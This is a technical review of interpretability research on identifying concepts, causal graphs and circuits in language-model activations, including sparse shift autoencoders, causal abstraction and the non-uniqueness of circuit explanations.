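The language-model experiment assumes that Meta's LLaMA-7B has already learned the latent variables up to a linear map, so it doesn't test the theorem. It builds on a steering method by Kenneth Li and colleagues that adds the average difference between activations for true and false answers. Rajendran and colleagues argue that, over a diverse set of pairs, everything except truthfulness averages out. This again depends on how the pairs vary. If sentiment rises by one unit in every pair of reviews, and the topic also moves one unit towards service in 80 per cent of them, the average difference in sentiment and topic is (1, 0.8), and more pairs of the same kind won't correct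 it.

Their variant gives more weight to training questions that resemble the current one. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was 25.7 per cent without steering, 28.8 per cent with the plain average and 29.5 per cent with the variant. The variant also changed the model's predictions more than the plain average did (KL divergence 0.41, compared with 0.27), so it isn't clearly an improvement.

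### Encoding differences between activations

Filtering requires somebody to judge texts by concept. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) requires only pairs of texts in which some unknown set of concepts changes. One example is the pair "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three of their five concepts.

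Let V be the set of concepts that change in at least one pair. If activations are a linear function of concepts, the difference δ between two activations depends only on the concepts in V. A sparse shift autoencoder therefore needs one code entry for each concept in V, and can ignore the rest of language. Its encoder r and decoder q are both linear apart from a constant, and training solves

minimise E‖δ − q(r(δ))‖² subject to E‖r(δ)‖₀ ≤ β

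where ‖·‖₀ counts the non-zero entries and β limits their average number. The guarantee has four assumptions:

- Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The directions of the concepts in V are linearly independent, so V can't contain more concepts than the activation has dimensions.
- The changes across all pairs span every dimension of V.
- For any two concepts in V, some pairs change the first and leave the second alone. Within each set of concepts that change together, the amounts vary continuously and in no fixed ratio.

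The first three assumptions identify the concept changes up to an invertible linear map. Adding the fourth, and setting β to the true average number of changes, reduces the ambiguity to order and scale. The proof generalises the counting in the review example. The correct code reconstructs every difference perfectly, so any other solution must too, and must therefore be a linear map of the correct code. A lemma that Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues published in 2023 then shows that every such map raises the average number of non-zero entries, unless it only reorders and rescales them.

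The diversity condition requires each concept to change alone in some pairs when there are only two concepts, but not when there are three. For example, some pairs of reviews could differ in sentiment and topic, others in sentiment and length, and the rest in topic and length. Rajendran and colleagues place the same condition on their filters. The concept directions can also be close together, whereas many dictionary-learning theorems need them to be nearly orthogonal.

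If the amounts of change don't vary, the objective can fail to identify the correct axes. Suppose every change in the reviews is one unit, so that the only differences are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), in equal numbers. The correct axes need 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 non-zero entries to represent the three differences. The axes (1, 0) and (1, 1) need 1 + 2 + 1, which is also 4, so the objective gives both pairs of axes the same score. Joshi and colleagues built one of their datasets with this mixture, using equal numbers of word pairs that change gender, language or both. Real activations vary from word to word, so the tie probably isn't exact.

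Training also replaces the count of non-zero entries with the sum of their absolute values, which the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose both concepts change by one unit in 80 per cent of the review pairs, and each changes alone in 10 per cent. The average sum is 1.8 with the correct axes but about 1.47 if a diagonal direction of length one replaces the topic axis. A tight limit would therefore exclude the correct axes first. This is the "labrador" problem again, and it is most likely when separate changes are rare.

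### Experiments with sparse shift autoencoders

On simulated differences with 3, 4 and 10 varying concepts, sparse shift autoencoders had an MCC of at least 0.99. The same autoencoder without the sparsity constraint scored between 0.77 and 0.87, as we would expect if it recovered the concepts only up to a linear map.

For language, Joshi and colleagues took final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B and measured the MCC against concept labels. They compared their method with a sparse autoencoder from the Gemma Scope collection and with a linear probe trained on the labels:

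| Pairs | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope SAE | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and French words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words differing in gender, language or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English words and their French or German equivalents | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| True and false answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
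| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The result in the third row is the most impressive, because the French and German directions probably overlap (both lead away from English) and the ordinary SAEs that Joshi and colleagues trained on the task did no better than Gemma Scope. But these word datasets contain only about 100 to 200 examples each, and several of the datasets vary just one concept, so they can't test whether the method separates concepts. The advantage over Gemma Scope on refusal is 0.01, smaller than the spread of 0.04 between runs. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, the method scored below a public SAE on sycophancy (0.43 compared with 0.49).

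The labelled probe did much better on sycophancy, refusal and biographies. Someone who already has labels for the concept they want would probably do better to use them.

The experiments also depart from the theorem in the length of the code. The theorem requires exactly one entry per varying concept, but nobody knows how many concepts vary in ordinary text, so the main experiments used as many entries as the activation has. In a separate test on the word datasets, the MCC was 0.99 with the correct length and between 0.70 and 0.76 with a longer code. Joshi and colleagues found that steering accuracy nevertheless rose with the longer code, which suggests that MCC is an imperfect guide to steering accuracy.

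### Starting from the model's responses

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) starts from differences in how a model responds, whereas pairs and filters rely on differences between texts. In the paper's main example, a language model reads a candidate's biography and answers whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It tends to answer yes for lawyers and doctors and no for painters and teachers. For middle-income occupations, such as accountants and lecturers, it answers yes more often for men than for women.

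This gives four classes of behaviour: high-income occupations, low-income occupations, middle-income men and middle-income women. Moving a biography between the two middle-income classes requires changing the person's gender, while moving it from the low-income class to the high-income class requires changing the occupation. A concept is a causal differentiating concept for two classes if it must change to move an example from the first class to the second, and if changing it alone is enough for at least some examples.

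The method takes activations and the class of each response, but no labels for gender or occupation. An expert can define the classes, or an algorithm can derive them by clustering the model's probabilities. Goyal and colleagues assume that the score of each class is a linear function of the concepts, and that every concept is the differentiating concept for some pair of classes.

A small network τ compresses each activation into a few numbers, one per concept, and training has two parts. First, a linear classifier must predict the class from these numbers. If there are more classes than concepts, and their score vectors point in enough different directions, perfect prediction identifies the concepts up to an affine map, by much the same argument that Roeder and colleagues used for next tokens. Second, for two classes k and l, the algorithm guesses a shift δₖₗ with a single non-zero entry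 and looks for examples that it connects:

min over i, j of ‖τ(xⱼ) − τ(xᵢ) − δₖₗ‖², with xᵢ in class k and xⱼ in class l

In effect, the algorithm searches for two biographies that happen to differ in one relevant concept. Together, the shifts must use every entry of the code. Goyal and colleagues prove that this identifies the concepts up to order and scale.

The proof seems to require a stronger condition than the loss enforces. If concepts vary continuously and the data are plentiful, we can rotate the axes slightly and still find some examples in the two classes that differ along a single rotated axis. The proof excludes this by requiring that all examples in the two classes differ along the learned axis, but the loss requires only a match. The algorithm compares each example with just five from the other class, which makes accidental matches rarer and may explain why the method works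 better than we would expect from the loss alone.

In the review example, suppose a model predicts whether the reviewer will return. It answers "yes" for positive reviews, "no" for negative reviews about food and "perhaps" for negative reviews about service. "No" and "perhaps" differ in topic, and "yes" and "no" differ in sentiment, so both concepts are recoverable. If the dataset contains only positive food reviews and negative service reviews, the model never answers "no". The "yes" and "perhaps" reviews then differ in both sentiment and topic, so the method cannot separate the two concepts. Topic would also be unrecoverable if the model's answer never depended on it, because the method is designed to find only concepts that affect the chosen behaviour.

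### Simulated salaries and real refusals

Goyal and colleagues tested the salary example on 20,000 real biographies, but they simulated the answers and designed them to satisfy their assumptions, so the gender bias is hypothetical. Their main measure was a disentanglement score, which is 1 if each learned number depends on at most one concept. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the full method scored 0.86, and a version without the search for single-concept shifts scored 0.05.

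Goyal and colleagues also tested public SAEs with 32,000 features. The two features that best predicted the answer scored at most 0.49 across the model's layers. Even when they used the true labels to choose the best feature for each concept, the highest score was 0.76. They acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat uneven, because the SAEs were not trained to predict this behaviour.

In a case study on real behaviour, they gave Llama-3.1-8B 500 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 500 "pseudo-harmful" ones, which sound dangerous but aren't (a question about how to kill a computer process would be an example). They grouped the prompts by the model's probability of refusing and used only these groups, not the three prompt categories, to learn two numbers for each prompt.

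In the resulting plot, harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts differ mainly along one axis, which Goyal and colleagues interpret as harmfulness. Pseudo-harmful and harmless prompts differ mainly along the other, which they interpret as topic. They report a similar pattern for Qwen-7B. This is a plausible account of refusal, since pseudo-harmful prompts share their topic with harmful prompts but are harmless.

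The plot is weak evidence for it, though. The loss rewards classes that differ along one axis and requires the shifts to use both axes, so three classes will tend to form an L shape whatever separates them. Goyal and colleagues also fixed the number of concepts at two and had no ground truth to compare with. They describe their sparsity assumption as unverifiable in this setting. A better test would vary topic and harmfulness separately in new prompts and check whether each change affects only the expected number.

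### Checking that concepts vary separately

The simplest check is to count the dimensions spanned by the differences between activations. If sentiment and topic always change in the same ratio, the differences lie on one line, and a researcher who expects two concepts will notice the missing dimension. But this tests only the assumption about span. If both concepts always change, but in varying ratios, the differences span a plane and the check does not reveal a problem.

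A more direct check is to list the concepts that might matter, have people or a language model label which of them change in a sample of pairs, and then count, for each concept and each other concept, the pairs in which the first changes and the second stays fixed. Ten concepts give 90 such counts, and none should be zero. Small counts are also a warning. If topic changes alone in 1 per cent of pairs, a dataset of 150 pairs has a 22 per cent chance of containing no such pair.

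This check can't find confounders that aren't on the list. For instance, if negative reviews are also longer, the recovered "sentiment" direction might partly represent length. One remedy is to write new pairs that change only sentiment and keep length fixed, and check whether the learned code changes in one entry.

Joshi and colleagues choose the learning rate and sparsity limit without labels, using agreement between runs with five different seeds. As with ordinary SAEs, though, agreement can't be used to detect an error that every run shares. For example, if sentiment and topic always change by equal amounts, every run will learn the same merged direction.

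### Whether choosing the pairs is supervision

Joshi and colleagues call the pairs a "weak form of supervision" in their abstract, but say in the introduction that the method needs no concept labels, contrastive pairs or other supervision about concepts. The pairs carry much less information than labels, since nobody has to name the concepts or mark which ones changed. The method could therefore, in principle, find a concept that nobody had thought of.

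The choice of pairs still determines what the method can find. For example, pairing reviews of the same restaurant removes whatever is fixed about the restaurant, and pairing reviews by the same reviewer removes that person's stable habits of style. Joshi and colleagues also chose the pairs in their experiments more deliberately than "unknown concepts" suggests. They built the word datasets around concepts they had picked beforehand, and for the realistic tests they used existing benchmarks with explicit contrastive pairs.

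They say that, in practice, prompts from a dataset can be paired at random. An earlier version of the paper, *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, suggested social media posts and their replies. Random pairing removes most of the need for supervision, but it makes the assumptions harder to satisfy. Two random reviews will almost always differ at least slightly in sentiment, length and formality. If all of these change in every pair, the diversity condition fails.

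Concepts that are usually absent are less of a problem, since one that occurs in 1 per cent of texts changes in only about 2 per cent of random pairs. But with enough random pairs, every concept in the dataset varies, so V contains all of them, and the theorem allows at most 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B. Random pairs therefore lose the main advantage of working with differences, which is that most concepts cancel and stay out of V.

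The other two methods also need human choices. Rajendran and colleagues need someone to apply filters that respond to the right concepts, though they don't need to know what each filter selects for. Goyal and colleagues need a behaviour to explain and a way to divide it into classes. They also used true concept labels from the biography experiment to tune the size and depth of their network, then reused those settings for refusal.

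Instead of labelling individual texts, researchers using these methods decide which texts or responses to compare. This often takes less work, and it helps when nobody knows the relevant concepts in advance. A report of "unsupervised" discovery should therefore include how the researchers chose the pairs, filters or classes, because a different choice could have produced different concepts. Text also contains comparisons that nobody has to select, because its words come in sequence, and some methods use that sequence to look for concepts and the causal relations between them.

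## Causal relations between latent concepts

An ordinary SAE may learn one feature for "appeals" and another for "affirmed", but its dictionary and codes don't represent how one depends on the other. A causal graph over concepts would represent these dependencies. An arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B even if every other concept in the graph were held fixed. To recover the graph, a researcher has to find the concepts, work out which ones influence each other, and determine the direction of each influence.

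### Three graphs over the same concepts

Suppose a patient writes "my headache gets worse in bright light", and a language model answers that they probably have a migraine. Migraine and light sensitivity then belong to three different graphs:

| Graph | Meaning of an arrow from A to B | Arrow in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Changing A would change B in the patient | Migraine → light sensitivity |
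| The writing of the text | Changing A would change what the patient writes | Light sensitivity → the words "bright light" |
| The network | Changing the feature for A would change the feature for B | Light sensitivity → migraine |

Migraine causes light sensitivity in the world, but in the network the representation of light sensitivity influences the representation of migraine. The second graph has no direct arrow from migraine to the words because a patient who has never heard of migraines could write the same sentence.

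The architecture limits which arrows the third graph can contain. As Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) explain in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, attention is the only route by which information passes between tokens. Each layer reads what earlier layers have written at the same token or earlier ones. Within a single run, a feature can therefore influence only features in later layers, not features in its own layer, even at later tokens. The next two methods take all their features from one layer, so their arrows can at most represent influence between the same concepts in earlier layers.

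### A linear model of concepts over time

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, model the activation at token t as a linear function of latent concepts, xₜ = g(zₜ), and each concept as

zₜ,ᵢ = Σ_τ Σⱼ Bᵢ,ⱼ,τ zₜ₋τ,ⱼ + Σⱼ Mᵢ,ⱼ zₜ,ⱼ + εₜ,ᵢ

The coefficients B describe time-delayed relations, such as an earlier mention of "appeals" raising a later "affirmed". The coefficients M describe relations within a single token, which must not form loops. The noise terms ε are independent of each other and across time.

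Their guarantee adapts an earlier theorem for nonlinear models. It calls two concepts linked if they remain dependent once every other concept at the same and neighbouring tokens is known. In words, the conditions are:

- **A1.** The latents have a smooth density that is positive everywhere.
- **A2.** Earlier latents change the distribution of later ones in enough independent ways.
- **A3.** No concept is linked to another that also shares all of its remaining links.
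- **A4.** Two concepts linked within a token have different causes among the earlier concepts.

If the fitted model reproduces the data with as few links as possible, A1 to A3 are enough to identify the concepts up to order and scale, and adding A4 also identifies the causal graph. A3 is needed because the method counts links. If "full date" had every link that "month" has, mixing some of "full date" into "month" would create no new link, so the method couldn't detect the mixture by counting links.

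A2 gives the past the role that context labels play in the theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues. It may be too much to ask of a linear model, though. Let formality f and legal vocabulary v follow

fₜ = 0.5fₜ₋₁ + noise, vₜ = 0.5vₜ₋₁ + 0.4fₜ + noise

Now replace v with u = v − 0.4f, the legal vocabulary beyond what formality predicts. Substituting gives

uₜ = 0.5uₜ₋₁ + 0.2fₜ₋₁ + noise

with the same noise as before. The mixing function can absorb the change of variable, so both models produce identical activations. But the first has an arrow within a token and the second has a time-delayed arrow instead. Each model needs three coefficients, so counting them doesn't help, and a penalty on their sum prefers the second model (1.2 against 1.4). The theorem seems able to exclude this tie only through A2, and it is doubtful that A2 can hold when the past does no more than shift the average of the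 present.

The method assumes linearity because nonlinear methods would take too long to train. They have to compute a Jacobian, the table of how strongly each variable responds to every other, at each training step. With several thousand dimensions, Song and colleagues estimate that each evaluation would take about ten seconds. Training needs millions of evaluations, and one million would take almost four months. In a linear model, the Jacobian is just the coefficients, which the method already has. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus penalties on the absolute sizes of the noise terms and of the coefficients in B and M.

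### Recovery in simulations and in Pythia

In a simulation with three latents, the method closely recovered B, M and the latents. This test was easier than one on real text would be. Song and colleagues supplied the causal order within each token, so the method only had to find the strengths of those causal links. Each sequence also had just two steps, and the first consisted of latents drawn at random with no relations between them, a starting point that continuous text doesn't have. That could break the tie between v and u, since u would depend on f in the first step while v would not.

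With 128 to 1,024 latents, the mean correlation with the true latents stayed at about 0.9. One nonlinear competitor ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, and another failed above 16 dimensions. This supports the claim that the method scales, but the score measures how well the method recovered the latents, not whether the causal arrows between them were correct.

The experiment on a real language model used activations from Pythia-160M on 50 million tokens, with delays of up to 20 tokens. The main examples come from a version with 3,072 features for 768-dimensional activations, so the mixing can't be assumed invertible without a further argument from sparsity. The method found a time-delayed arrow from "appeals" to "affirmed" in legal texts, and another from nationality adjectives such as "Japanese" to the nouns that follow them (coefficient 0.81). Within a token, it found arrows between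 two kinds of legal citation (0.23) and from months to full dates (0.02).

Song and colleagues also compared legal texts that contain the "appeals" pattern with texts that don't. They divided the coefficient for the expected relation by the standard deviation of all coefficients, which gave 19.95 for their method and 0.54 for a regression on ordinary SAE features. The method also scored higher on XML files (8.63 against 0.94) and emails (2.66 against 0.74). These ratios are hard to compare because the method uses a penalty that pushes its coefficients towards zero, which shrinks the standard deviation and raises the score for any relation whose coefficient stays above zero.

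The arrows match patterns a reader would expect, but the feature labels are less stable than the examples suggest. Feature 2592 stands for a court's location in one example, and for "research", "magazine" and "module" in others. An arrow into this feature could therefore combine several unrelated patterns.

"Appeals" and "affirmed" best fit the second of the three graphs. American appellate judgments tend to have "appeals" near the top and "affirmed" near the end, regardless of how the network processes them. To test whether the network uses "appeals" to predict "affirmed", a researcher would have to alter the "appeals" feature and check whether "affirmed" becomes less likely.

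### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, look for graphs specific to a reasoning task. They ran GPT-2 Medium on three sets of questions, using 300 examples from each, and averaged the activations at layer 12 over all the tokens in a prompt. An SAE trained only on these prompts turned each average into 256 features, 13 of them active. They kept the 64 most frequently active features and fitted weights W to minimise

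‖C − CW‖² + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂h(W)

Each row of C holds one prompt's feature values, so the first term measures how badly the features predict one another. The second term favours graphs with few arrows. The third term is h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − 64, where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. It is zero exactly when the graph has no loops. Because h is differentiable, gradient descent can search over graphs. This step is named after DAGMA, although DAGMA uses a log-determinant instead, according to *DAG Structure Learning with Node-Varying Heavy-Tailed Disturbances* (2026).

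The resulting graphs had 226 to 260 arrows. Meherab and colleagues treat their values of h, slightly above 0.0005, as effectively zero. But five pairs of features with arrows in both directions, each with a weight of 0.1, would also give an h of 0.0005, so the graphs may still contain loops.

Least squares is also unreliable for inferring causal direction. Suppose feature A has variance 4 and causes B, with B = 0.5A plus noise of variance 1. With the correct arrow, the unexplained variance is 4 for A and 1 for B, or 5 in total. With the arrow reversed, it is 2 for each, or 4 in total, so least squares picks the wrong graph. Multiplying B by three changes the totals to 13 and 20, and least squares then picks the correct graph. *dotears* (2023) proves that, in general, when A has the larger noise variance, least squares chooses correctly only if the weight is at least √(1 − σ_B²/σ_A²), where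 σ_A² and σ_B² are the noise variances. In the original example, this threshold is 0.87, and the weight is only 0.5.

*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach et al., 2021) found that causal discovery methods that score graphs by squared error are highly sensitive to rescaling. This is a problem for SAE features, because even the best identifiability theorems leave the features' scale undetermined. *Learning Non-Gaussian SEMs with Conditional Risk* (2026) states that squared-error scores are guaranteed to find the true graph only if the noise variances are equal or known. Other methods can use non-Gaussian noise to determine causal direction without this condition.

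### What the causal fidelity score measures

To evaluate the graphs, Meherab and colleagues set a feature to zero and measured the average change in the features its arrows point to. They divided this effect by the same effect for a randomly chosen feature, capped the ratio at 10, and averaged over 20 pairs. The averages over three datasets and five seeds were:

| How the features were chosen | Causal fidelity score |
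|---|---|
| Most outgoing arrows in the graph | 5.65 |
| "Tracing" | 3.38 |
| SAE activation size | 2.48 |
| Random | 1.03 |

The "tracing" baseline ranks features by variance, and doesn't involve the corrupted runs of the original tracing method.

The score's formula calculates downstream effects from CW, the fitted linear model, without running GPT-2 again. Larger effects would be good evidence if they occurred in GPT-2 itself. In the fitted model, setting feature i to zero changes the prediction for feature j by Wᵢⱼ times the value of i, so the test relies on the arrows it is meant to check. In the example with A and B, the reversed arrow has a weight of 1, so setting B to zero appears to have a large effect on A when it actually has none.

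Uneven graphs also raise the score. A random feature without outgoing arrows has no effect, so the ratio for its pair reaches the cap of 10. If 52 per cent of the random features had no outgoing arrows and the others had the same effect as the chosen ones, the score would still be about 5.7. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios reach the cap for this reason, which makes their random baseline puzzling. If half of all features had no outgoing arrows, a quarter of random pairs would compare a connected feature with an unconnected one, and these pairs alone would contribute 2.5 to the baseline average.

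A random graph scored close to 1 in their ablation, but this gives little reason to think that the learned arrows are correct. With 226 arrows placed at random, only about 3 per cent of features would have no outgoing arrow, so few pairs would reach the cap. The experiment does show that the learned arrows are concentrated on certain features.

### Concepts and counterfactuals from the model itself

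In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) try to build, without using activations, a graph of how a model gets from a text, through the concepts it identifies, to a classification. The model first labels a set of texts and proposes concepts that distinguish the labels. For each text, it then records which labels each concept supports. In a medical task, for instance, it might mark "headache" as evidence for both migraine and sinusitis.

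Next, the model rewrites the texts one concept at a time. It might change "a strong headache that gets worse in the light" to "a strong headache since this morning" when asked to weaken the link between light sensitivity and migraine. The algorithm keeps a rewrite if the intended concept changes and no more than one or two others do. Each accepted text is then used for further rewrites, over 11 rounds. Finally, a causal discovery algorithm that allows loops builds the graph from the expanded dataset.

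Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied the method to Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-OSS-20b for three tasks: disease diagnosis, film reviews and preferences between answers. On average, a node's direct causes in the graph predicted it better than other sets of concepts. For the final label, the advantage was between 2 and 8 percentage points. The comparison left out any set that contained all the direct causes, so every alternative lacked at least one of them. Predictive accuracy also can't establish which way causation runs, since an effect can predict its cause.

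On disease diagnosis, the three models proposed similar concepts, but the causal arrows between those concepts differed. We would expect this if the graphs describe the models rather than the diseases, though unstable estimation could also cause it.

Unlike the other two methods, this one rewrites texts, so it can produce combinations of concepts that rarely occur naturally. But the filter may remove the most important evidence. If changing one concept really does change the values the model assigns to three others, the algorithm rejects the rewrite. These values also come from the model's answers to separate questions, and Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that such answers may not faithfully reflect how the model makes its prediction.

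### Co-occurrence, hidden causes and loops

When two features often occur together, one can appear to influence the other. Song and colleagues note that their strongly linked features tend to be active in very similar contexts. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, list co-activation and redundancy among the causes of spurious arrows between SAE features. They therefore test complete sets of parents against smaller and alternative sets, and require a feature to improve reconstruction beyond what its parents contribute.

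Even a reliable arrow of this sort needn't be causal. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) studies hierarchies in which an arrow from "tennis" to "tennis racket" means that "tennis racket" implies "tennis". The arrow from "month" to "full date" in Pythia may well reflect the same kind of implication, since a full date contains a month.

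Time order helps establish the direction of causation, because a later word can't have caused an earlier one, but it doesn't exclude a common cause. For example, a document being an appellate judgment could produce both "appeals" and "affirmed" without either word influencing the other. Song and colleagues' model can represent this common cause if "appellate judgment" is one of its latents, but its independent noise terms rule out any common cause outside the graph.

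Some discovery methods allow for a latent common cause. In *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm that adds a latent variable when the covariances indicate one. For example, if a single interest in biology drives the answers to four survey questions, the covariances between the first two answers and the last two form a matrix of rank one. They applied the algorithm to questionnaires, which have far fewer variables than an SAE has features.

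Selection can also make concepts dependent. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) give the example of wheels and handlebars, which occur together in pictures of bicycles without causing each other, because a bicycle requires both. Their graphs have arrows from the parts to the whole, and they prove that the concepts are identifiable if the graph is sparse enough. Their experiments are on image models, but *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) contains a similar theorem for discrete concepts in text.

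The assumption that a causal graph has no loops is easier to defend for a network than for concepts. During a single run, influence passes only to later layers, so a graph with a separate node for each feature, layer and token can't contain a loop. Merging a feature's nodes across layers can create one. For example, "migraine" in layer 3 might strengthen "light sensitivity" in layer 6, which strengthens "migraine" in layer 9. Mutually exclusive concepts, such as "past tense" and "present tense", cause a related problem because each suppresses the other and neither comes first. A method that forbids loops has to leave out such a relation or give it an arbitrary direction.

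### Testing arrows inside the network

Solinsky and Pakhomov removed SAE features for plural nouns from Pythia-70M's activations on prompts such as "the men in the park" and measured the change in the model's preference between many pairs of verbs, such as "are" and "is". Using many pairs helps distinguish features for grammatical number from features that merely favour one verb.

Removing the plural features made the model choose singular verbs, and adding them made it choose plural ones. The singular features were less effective, which suggests that the model marks plural and represents singular mostly as the absence of that mark. The larger models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

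Some features that reliably occurred on plural nouns had no effect on the verb. A graph learned from co-occurrence could easily have included arrows from them. Another feature affected the verb only when other words stood between it and the subject, so an arrow can be present in some sentences and absent in others. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) also suggests that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its influence. Among ten SAE features for names, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects when removed (r = −0.56), though with so few features this could be chance.

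Testing every possible arrow by intervention would take a lot of compute. The 3,072 features in the Pythia experiment form about 9.4 million ordered pairs, before counting layers, delays and contexts. Learned graphs could reduce the work by narrowing down which arrows to test, and this is probably the best use for the current graphs. The interventions would have to compare features in different layers.

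Even then, removing the "appeals" direction might make "affirmed" less likely only because the direction also partly encodes "legal document". And a positive result would establish a causal relation only within the network. Showing that migraine causes light sensitivity in patients would still require medical evidence, even if a model's features respond to one another exactly as expected.

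## Whether circuits, algorithms and steering directions are unique

Interpretability papers usually describe an algorithm and where in the network it runs, as well as the variables the network represents. For example, a paper might claim that GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" by finding the repeated name and suppressing it, and that particular attention heads carry out each step. Even if the evidence determined every variable in this explanation, another algorithm might pass the same tests, or the same algorithm might fit a different part of the network.

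### Causal abstraction

Researchers often test such claims with causal abstraction, a framework that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop for neural networks. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. An alignment gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons, with no overlap, and a function that translates the group's activations into the variable's values. Some neurons can stay unassigned. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm,

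τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

where τ translates the network's state and ω translates the intervention. It must make no difference whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm computes Y₁ (whether shapes 1 and 2 match) and Y₂ (whether shapes 3 and 4 match), then checks whether Y₁ = Y₂. They built a network by hand in which four neurons correspond to Y₁ and another four to Y₂.

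An interchange intervention runs the model on one input, the base, but gives a chosen variable the value it has on another input, the source:

| Run | Y₁ | Y₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: triangle, triangle, triangle, square | true | false | false |
| Source: square, triangle, triangle, triangle | false | true | false |
| Base, with Y₁ from the source | false | false | true |

In the network, the experimenter copies the four neurons for Y₁ from the source run into the base run. This is activation patching with a prediction attached, since the algorithm says the answer should change to "true". Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs for which the network gives the predicted answer:

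IIA = (1/N²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[network(b, s) = algorithm(b, s)]

Three kinds of shape give N = 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 pairs for Y₁. The hand-built network gives the predicted answer on all of them. But a wrong alignment can also score well above zero. If we picked four neurons that do nothing, the intervention would never change the answer. That is correct whenever base and source have the same Y₁, which is true of 5/9 of the pairs, so the IIA would be 0.56.

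Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Experimenters therefore apply an invertible alignment map φ to the activation, swap some of the new coordinates, and map the result back with φ⁻¹. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a φ, usually a rotation, that gives high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an abstraction still holds under any invertible reparameterisation of the network. The definition of abstraction therefore gives no reason to prefer rotations, so the choice of permitted maps is an assumption of the method.

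### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the criteria used in mechanistic interpretability allow only one explanation of a network. They trained networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

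Starting from circuits, they ran every subgraph as its own network and kept the "perfect" ones, which made no errors. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a perfect circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value follows from the neuron's activation. They also searched in the other direction, starting from a formula for XOR and looking for neurons that match its intermediate steps with an IIA of 1.

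The network had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 interpretations in total. A search in the other direction, starting from just two algorithms, found 159 perfect minimal mappings between the algorithms and the network ("minimal" excludes mappings that a broader one includes). Each algorithm fitted the network perfectly in several places.

These totals include some fairly trivial differences. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of a single circuit. One neuron in it has three activation levels, depending on whether zero, one or two inputs are on. The neuron computes NAND ("not both") if the middle level counts as 1, and NOR ("neither") if it counts as 0. These readings conflict only because the method requires yes-or-no variables, and a variable for the number of inputs that are on would cover both.

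The 24 interpretations use only six ways of drawing these lines. Each has four versions, which differ in what a gate would do with combinations that never occur. For example, one later neuron can be read as an OR of NAND and NOR or as a copy of NAND. The two readings differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which no input can produce. An experimenter could create that combination by patching and see which reading is right.

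Four formulas passed the test in the same network. Two of them, "NAND and OR" and "neither AND nor NOR", describe the same computation on the same neurons with the labels for true and false swapped. The other two differ from each other in the same way. The circuit-first search already excludes such swaps, so they don't explain its much larger counts.

As the hidden layers widened from 2 to 5 neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that leave out more than 30 per cent of the network. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

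Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to four gates, perhaps because a network with more to compute has less spare capacity. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" also tests a larger network than those it trains on logic gates, one that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Enumerating all of this network's circuits was infeasible, so the paper searches only the last few layers, which have three neurons each, using the activations from the earlier layers as input. These last layers alone contain 3,209 valid circuits. The full network has at least as many, because each of them can be combined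 with the whole of the earlier layers, which trivially reproduce their own output.

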